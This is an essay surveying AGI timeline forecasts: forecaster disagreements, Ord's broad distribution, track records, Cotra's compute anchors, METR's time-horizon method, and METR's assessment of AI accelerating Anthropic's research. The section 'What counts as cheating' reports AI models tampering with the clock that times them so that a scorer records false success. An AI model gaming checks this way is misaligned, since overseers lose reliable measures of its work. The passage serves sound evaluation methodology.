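Different definitions of AGI account for several years of the spread. The medians for the two Metaculus questions are four years apart, even though they come from the same day and similar crowds. Legg expects full AGI, which could devise new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI.

But definitions can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute, because the earlier forecast is for the harder milestone. A TED-AI has to match the top experts, not just the 90th-percentile professional, so it should pass the Institute's test or come very close. Somebody who gives TED-AI a 50% chance before 2028 should therefore give the Institute's AGI at least about the same chance. Yet the median superforecaster expects the Institute's AGI about twenty years later.

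Conditions matter more for the near dates, where even a moderate chance of a deliberate slowdown considerably lowers the probability of AGI by 2027. But they do little to reconcile the AI Futures Project's forecast with the superforecasters'. A slowdown could move a median from around 2028 to 2047 only if it were more likely than not and lasted most of two decades.

The Institute's condition works in the opposite direction. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. The experts' unconditional median is later than the 2050 that people usually quote. (This is rough, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.)

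Some of the gap may come from when the forecasters answered. In November, Eli Lifland moved his median for a SAR from about 2030 to 2027, and the Institute's panellists have not had the same chance to revise their forecasts. If the superforecasters also moved theirs three years earlier, their forecast would be 2044. If they instead cut their remaining wait by the same proportion as Lifland did, it would be in the early 2030s. It isn't obvious which guess is better, so the old panel dates are weak evidence of what the panellists would say today.

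The remaining disagreement is about how close current AI is to AGI, and the two sides attract different people. Someone who thinks AGI is near is more likely to give up another career to study it. Lifland discounted the views of AI safety researchers for this reason in 2021, when his own median was 2060. Superforecasters made their names on questions about wars and elections, where expecting little to change is often a good strategy, but it may be a poor one for forecasting AGI.

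The November forecasters disagree much less with one another. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50% and the AI Futures Project puts it above, but he calls his figure "not so far under". Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is close to the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI before 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all reacting to the same report by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, which found that AI progress at the company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence before publication, as Mother Jones points out, so most readers can't check how much the report should change their views.

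### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, thinks most people are too confident about AGI in one direction or the other. His median forecast is 2038, but his 80% range is more informative, running from about three years to more than a hundred years away. He also says he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

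He starts by noting that well-informed people disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and that many of them give a very wide probability distribution when asked for a full one. Anyone who picks one side and plans around its central date has to believe they understand something the other side has missed.

Ord thinks trends don't settle the matter either, because nobody knows how much more AI must be able to do before it counts as AGI. AI has repeatedly gone from weak to nearly perfect scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), and then people have found something else it couldn't do. There may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. Ord also expects growth in computing power to slow. If very powerful AI hasn't appeared by the early or middle 2030s, it may need new ideas, and their timing is hard to predict. This is why his distribution extends so far into the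 future.

Ord wants governments to prepare for early AGI and also to start work that takes years. If a five-year project has a 50% chance of being useless because AGI arrives first, but would otherwise do ten times as much good as a one-year project, its expected value is still five times as high.

He said this on 2 July, and the evidence since then might be expected to have narrowed the range. In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's findings imply. Mowshowitz thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no significant chance.

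An example shows how far this reply goes. Suppose someone holds roughly Ord's distribution, with a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by mid-2029, a 50% chance that it arrives by mid-2038 and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. She then sees evidence that is five times as likely (a made-up figure) if transformative AI is less than three years away as it is if the wait is longer. Her odds on arrival by mid-2029 rise from 1:9 to 5:9, or a probability of about 36%, and her median moves to about 2034. But her probability that it takes more than a century only falls from 10% to 7%.

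So recent evidence can shift the near end of a broad distribution a lot while barely changing the far end. The dispute is then about whether five is the right number. If we would see faster AI research shortly before AGI but hardly ever otherwise, the number should be much higher. If we would also see it in a world where AI automates programming and then stalls, as Ord thinks quite possible, it might be two. Mowshowitz is closer to Ord on this than he sounds, because he also warns against any plan that fails if nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

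### How past forecasts have turned out

Almost no forecast of AGI itself has reached its predicted date, so people judge forecasters by their predictions about smaller things. The most useful recent attempt is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), which compares 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025.

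| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
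| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on the first two questions, so the typical panellist missed by even more. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

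Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. A week later the proof had passed its main technical checks, according to Inc. Russia. Mathematicians have not yet fully accepted either result. If either is correct, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late.

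These six misses largely share one cause. Todd says he went wrong mainly because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. It did, so everyone who had expected a slowdown guessed too low on nearly every question.

Forecasters also did better over a shorter period. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of that year, but it reached only 81%. They underestimated revenue by a factor of about two. So forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress.

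#### AI 2027 against 2025

*AI 2027* contains many predictions specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real progress with the scenario's. For example, if something took 16 months instead of the predicted 12, real progress was at 75% of the scenario's pace.

Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified at 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months late, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Progress on the length of coding tasks AI can complete was either on schedule or a third slower than predicted, depending on whether one uses the intended forecast or the published graph, which contained an error.

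The 65% depends on some choices of method, and the two men had an obvious interest in the result. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, but they thought that was a worse measure. By August 2026 they and a colleague had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also admitted that the scenario was clearly wrong on politics, since it had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026 and nothing like that seems to have happened.

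This is a good record for a detailed scenario, and better than the superforecasters' over the same period. But the predictions checked so far are the easy ones, about the period before AI takes over AI research and the scenario becomes extraordinary.

#### Kokotajlo's moving median

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts show how much even a specialist's predicted date can change. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs them from old posts and messages. His median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By late 2022, when he joined OpenAI, it was 2027, and it stayed there for about two years.

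He then moved his forecast later, to 2028 in February 2025, to the end of 2029 that August, and to December 2030 in January 2026. Several newspapers reported this as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. His forecast did move later, but the newspapers were partly comparing his old most likely year with his new median.

It reversed almost at once. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought his median for the automation of coding forward from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August he gave a SAR a 50% chance before 2029, and in November he thought it likely in 2027. (These are easier milestones than AGI in his sense, so the dates don't form a single series.)

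Within two years, his median moved more than three years later and then most of the way back, though he never put the event more than about five years away. These changes shouldn't count against him, because ignoring new evidence would be worse. But they show how much one year's news can change a forecast, which is a good reason to read his latest date as the middle of a wide range. He may also have been wrong to abandon his 2022 forecast, which could still prove right.

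Others who follow AI closely have been similarly surprised. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), Ajeya Cotra published predictions in January 2026 and was reporting by early March that events had already begun to overtake them. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

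### Does a good record on benchmarks carry over to AGI?

The superforecasters expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. Whether their AGI dates are also too late depends on how they arrived at them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. For those people the two beliefs are linked, so a surprise about one should change the other.

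But someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take decades, because they think the tests measure little of what matters. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the staff of Mechanize, an AI start-up, who expect AGI later than he does. A person with Mechanize's view could have predicted every score in Todd's table correctly and kept the same late date for AGI.

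Evidence from the same 18 months partly supports that view. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than those it can complete on tests, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, the people who best predicted benchmark results were predicting a poor measure of what AI can do in real work.

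AI revenue makes it hard to believe that progress has been confined to tests. Customers don't pay for benchmark scores, and they have spent more on AI than nearly every group of forecasters expected. Even *AI 2027* projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. This doesn't show that AGI is near, because a very useful product can be a long way from replacing its users.

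The superforecasters' dates for AGI should probably be earlier, since they predicted slow progress on benchmarks, slow revenue growth and late AGI together, and were wrong about the first two. Nobody can say how much earlier, because we can't convert a three-year miss on a mathematics test into years of error about AGI without a theory of how progress on one leads to the other.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. Under Todd's rule for company leaders, the wait could be up to three times as long as the nearly two years Anthropic predicted, which would make autumn 2030 the latest date. Todd derived the rule from much smaller predictions over much shorter periods,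 so it may not apply here.

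## How are present trends turned into a date?

Forecasters turn trends into dates in two main ways. They can estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI, then work out when a developer could afford that much. Or they can measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person, and extend the trend to tasks that take people a month or a year. A newer approach starts from measurements of how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Researchers have measured the trends fairly well, but they have much less evidence about how much computation or what task length would be enough for AGI.

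### When could somebody afford the computation?

For several years the most influential forecast of the first kind was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (TAI stands for "transformative AI"). Nobody knew how to build such a system, so Cotra started from the human brain. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, give or take a factor of a hundred.

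Cotra then guessed in six ways how much computation training would take. The lowest guess was based on a human lifetime. A brain that does 10^15 operations a second does 10^24 in a billion seconds, or nearly 32 years. The highest was based on evolution, and was about 10^41 operations, her estimate of the total done by all the nervous systems in the history of animal life. She gave little weight to either extreme and most of the weight to three guesses that assumed an artificial neural network roughly as powerful as the brain. These three applied what researchers had learned about how much more training bigger networks need. They differed in how long the network would have to act before getting feedback on its performance, from seconds to years.

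The last step was to work out what developers could afford:

affordable effective compute = money spent × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms.

Round numbers close to Cotra's show how this produces a date. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations. Suppose that this price halves every two and a half years, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed at the same rate. Suppose also that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and that spending then doubles every two years. By 2040 a dollar buys 256 times as many operations, algorithms are 256 times as efficient, and the largest run costs about $180 billion. Together, these make that run equivalent to about 10^33 operations with 2020 algorithms. Someone who was sure that transformative AI needed that much computation would therefore expect it around 2040. Cotra wasn't sure of any figure, and her combined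 guesses gave a median of about 2050.

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI to about 2040. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation, which is a lower bar, and she had come to think that training on short tasks might achieve more than she had assumed.

Her largest error was probably underestimating the speed of progress. The assumptions in the example above imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. By the mid-2020s, the computation used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit of computation about three times as effective every year, so effective compute was growing roughly twelvefold a year. A ten-thousandfold increase takes about ten years at the slower rate and less than four at the faster one.

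Taken at face value, the lifetime guess also looks wrong. GPT-4 did not transform the world, though outside estimates suggest that OpenAI trained it in 2022 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly twenty times the lifetime figure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the whole approach was misconceived. He argued that two machines can solve the same problem with vastly different amounts of computation, so we can infer little from the brain's computation about how much an artificial system would need. I think he is mostly right about the individual guesses, which span 17 powers of ten. But the exact requirement matters less when effective compute grows faster. At twelvefold a year, developers would cross Cotra's entire range in about 16 years, if they could sustain that pace for so long.

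### How METR measures a time horizon

The second method needs no theory of the brain. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, AI soon gets nearly perfect scores on each new test, and nobody can compare a score on one test with a score on the next. METR puts all its tasks on a single scale, the time that a skilled person needs to do them. The procedure has four steps:

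1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. The set in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, ran from one second to 16 hours.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
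3. It gives the AI the same tasks, with six attempts at each.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

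A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, so the AI's chances on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

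### From 16 hours to a working year

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. To extend the trend, a forecaster picks a target length and counts the doublings:

number of doublings = log2(target ÷ 16 hours).

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7 doublings away. The date then depends on how long each doubling takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of seven months since 2019, but since 2024 it has been closer to four months.

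| Task length | Doublings from March 2026 | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |

METR's newer measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), use a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

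These figures fit the faster column well. Sixteen hours in March, doubling every four months, comes to about 45 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. Starting again from 40 hours in September and doubling every 3.6 months gives April 2027 for a working month and May 2028 for a working year. The agreement gives some support to the four-month trend, but it is only one new data point, and the starting figure of 16 hours was a lower bound.

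### Will the doublings continue?

A forum post on the January measurements, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers strengthen whatever led to correct answers. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, that spending can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

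This is a good reason to expect slower growth at some point, but the November figures show no sign of it yet. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a team at Wharton that fitted various curves to METR's data in early 2026 and predicted that the trend would soon level off. The next model released was already well above their forecast. METR doesn't fit curves that level off, because the early part looks just like an exponential, and small changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously.

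The essay recommends understanding what produces a trend before guessing when it will end. Here, the causes are computing power, money and algorithms, the quantities in Cotra's equation. The time-horizon method can't predict how long these will keep growing, and they face physical and financial limits, so its forecasts for 2030 deserve much less trust than its forecasts for 2027.

### How firm are the measurements?

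#### Half the time, or four times out of five

Most headlines use the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, that was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If that gap of 3.4 doublings persisted, a forecaster who required 80% success would add 14 months to every date in the four-month column. The gap seems to have been smaller for Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was about four hours, and would add at least eight months.

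In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responds to people who said that Mythos had "broken" the graph. He points out that Mythos had nearly run out of tasks only at the 50% success standard, and that many tasks remained at 80% or 95%. He thinks unreliability is the central problem with this kind of AI, and a 50% standard leaves it out.

How much reliability matters depends on how long the work takes to check. If a program can test the result in seconds, an AI that succeeds half the time may be very useful. If a senior engineer has to spend a day looking for the mistake, even an 80% success rate may be too low. Running the AI several times helps less when it fails at the same tasks every time, as with GPT-5.

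METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, and the curve can't be used to estimate one. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives about seven seconds, which mostly shows how unreliable the curve is so far from the middle. Also, if 2% of the tasks in a set were faulty, even a perfect AI could never reach 99% on that set.

#### Too few long tasks

To find where an AI starts to fail, METR needs tasks that are too hard for it. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable.

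*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months if the time horizon doubles every four months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration early in the year could have been a statistical accident.

The November task set partly addresses the problem by including longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human completion times are estimates. Measuring the times of long tasks would be expensive. At $150 an hour, paying one person to attempt a month-long task would cost about $25,000, and a year-long task would cost $300,000. METR would need several people for each task, and some of those people would fail.

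#### What counts as cheating

An AI asked to make a program run faster may instead tamper with the clock that times it. The automatic scorer records this as a success, so METR flags suspicious attempts, has people review them, and rescores them where necessary.

An invented example shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. An AI makes six attempts at each of several 16-hour tasks. On average, it succeeds honestly three times, fails once and cheats twice. If METR counts cheating as failure, the AI's success rate is 50%, so its 50% horizon is 16 hours. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the success rate is 75%, and the 50% horizon would be about 105 hours on a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5. If METR counts cheating as success, the success rate is 83%, and the 50% horizon would be about 250 hours on the same curve.

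Counting cheating as failure seems right for anyone who wants to know what they can safely delegate. But it may understate the AI's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work without one. Better training against cheating could then lengthen the measured horizon without making the AI more capable.

### Do long tasks lead to AGI?

Even if METR could measure a one-year horizon perfectly, it would apply only to a particular collection of tasks. METR is clear that such a horizon doesn't mean AI could do all the work a person does in a year.

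METR's contractors come to each task without any background, so they resemble new hires more than experienced staff. A task that takes them two hours might take a programmer who knows the project much less time. This makes the horizon look longer than it would if it were measured against experienced staff. If the gap is a constant factor of two, correcting for it delays the forecast date by only one doubling time. The forecast would be further off if the gap grows with the length of the task, which it may, because the longer people work on something, the more they rely on what they have already learned about it.

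METR also finds that time horizons differ widely between kinds of work. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other domains, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons there generally grew exponentially too, but from very different starting points, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If an essential part of a job has a horizon 100 times shorter than coding's, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or more than two years at the four-month pace.

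The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes through the differences that METR itself lists. A program must be able to score the result, which leaves little room for judgement. The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to economise on a scarce resource, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

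That goes too far. A measure that has tracked more than seven years of progress, from models that could barely write a paragraph to models that complete a week of programming, must reflect something real. Second Thoughts argues more moderately that the original study is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive but is evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

METR's newest tasks address the complaint about judgement. In one, models had to design tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal reports, however, that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model had been clearly below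 it a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to draw a trend yet.

METR has also tried a measure that has no pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July comparison of how much AI and people have to spend to achieve the same improvement. The test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved none. At best, AI was better value for budgets up to about $3,300, or 22 hours of a person's time, and people were better value above that. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since.

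### What happens on real research work

The most serious challenge to the trend comes from the companies' own data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's AI agents complete tasks that its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

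Naam compared these figures, and similar ones from Google, with what the METR trend implies. He puts the real 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He set the OpenAI figure higher than the company's own data would give, to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks set by researchers and for faults in the agents' tools. To estimate what METR's method would find, he used a general index of AI ability, on which five points correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. This gave about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, respectively 41 and 33 times longer than the real horizons. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the horizon on real tasks by a factor of more than a hundred.

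Part of this gap may come from how people time the tasks. Naam acknowledges an estimate that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a tenfold difference in speed would leave only about a threefold gap to explain. *AI 2027* had also expected real work to be harder than the benchmark. OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, but METR and the AI Futures Project don't appear to have answered Naam's article publicly.

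A constant gap would not change the forecasts much. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses the same comparison to argue that AI is a normal technology.

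OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. If we fit a curve like METR's to the two success rates for October, placing each at the middle of its range of task lengths, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes, the same as Naam's adjusted figure. The same method gives about 13 minutes for March, so the 80% horizon hardly grew in seven months. But the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes over the same period, doubling every five months, which is not far from the benchmark trend.

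Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the pattern makes sense if AI is learning to complete many longer tasks while continuing to fail at a persistent share of short ones. In that case, Naam would be right that AI is becoming reliable much more slowly than the graphs suggest, though the range of things it can sometimes do would still be growing quickly, as people who extend the 50% trend believe.

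The data also have weaknesses. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Such changes could also hide improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems. In its first report on the subject, in September, OpenAI said it had used another AI system to judge whether the agents succeeded and had excluded cases where the outcome was unclear. The same report found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

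The date chosen for AGI depends largely on how reliable and independent its agents must be. A company can automate a good deal of research with agents that fail half the time, if it can easily recognise the failures. To dismiss all its researchers, as in the AI Futures Project's test for a SAR, it would need agents that catch their own mistakes and choose sensible work without being told. Agents with a working-month horizon at 50% success in spring 2027 could make the partial automation possible while replacing all the researchers remained years away.

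## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic, perhaps by a lot. The best estimate comes from METR, which concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR had unusually good access to the company's data, but Anthropic stopped it from publishing most of the important evidence. The public evidence is also consistent with a much smaller effect.

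### What METR found at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

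METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine results from many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

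The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and how to treat task difficulty. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these choices fit the data about equally well.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR offers two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the doubling is an artefact.

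Newer, unreleased models, by contrast, raise METR's figure above the acceleration of 1.7 that Anthropic reported when it released a model called Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR counted each one from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

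The public models alone are consistent with one big leap, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise the same pace as before. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the extra points from internal models rule that out. According to Brinsa, METR takes the more cautious view that they make a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

All of this evidence concerns tasks that can be clearly specified and graded. METR says it is unsure how far the gains extend to messier work. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum scores on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

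### Did Anthropic just catch up?

The best public objection to METR's interpretation is in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread of short posts begun that year and still running when METR published. It points out that OpenAI had sped up by about the same factor as Anthropic back in 2024, when AI could not have been doing much of the research, though it doesn't dispute that Anthropic sped up.

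In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on Epoch's public index, and kept to the new pace. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also doubled suddenly, but not until late 2025, and it was roughly steady before and after. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later.

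If that is right, the doubling is a one-off, and most of it would have happened without AI assistance. It would also explain why neither company has doubled its pace twice. OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily too, so if AI assistance alone could double a company's pace, we might expect a second break in OpenAI's trend.

METR partly agrees, and thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It lists an unusually slow period at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as one reason its estimate might be too high. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but a company can also speed up its progress by using its training compute more productively.

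A switch to a better training method should move a company from one steady pace to another, whereas AI assistance should keep raising the pace as the assistants improve. METR says that some growth rates had recently risen further, which favours the AI-assistance explanation, though outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is. Public data would not show a recent speed-up in models that OpenAI hasn't released, just as they would not have shown some of the speed-up at Anthropic.

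Nostalgebraist's explanation probably accounts for much of what happened in late 2025. It is less convincing for autumn 2026, the period METR's claim about AI mainly concerns.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It reached this figure by judgement rather than calculation, and calls it substantially uncertain. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

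The argument behind the guess is sensible. Each improvement in AI tends to be harder to find than the last, and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. METR therefore expected that a clear acceleration would require a remarkable increase in some research input other than computing power. AI assistance is an obvious candidate, since Anthropic's use of it has grown enormously.

It isn't the only one, though. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend on staff, data and experiments.

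At Anthropic, AI mostly assists human researchers. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". Brinsa's most concrete example of this help comes from a researcher, who said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

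#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

These gaps matter more for the 80% figure than for the doubling. Anyone can roughly estimate the pace by comparing the benchmark scores of Anthropic's public models, but separating the effect of AI from the effect of hiring requires information from inside the company.

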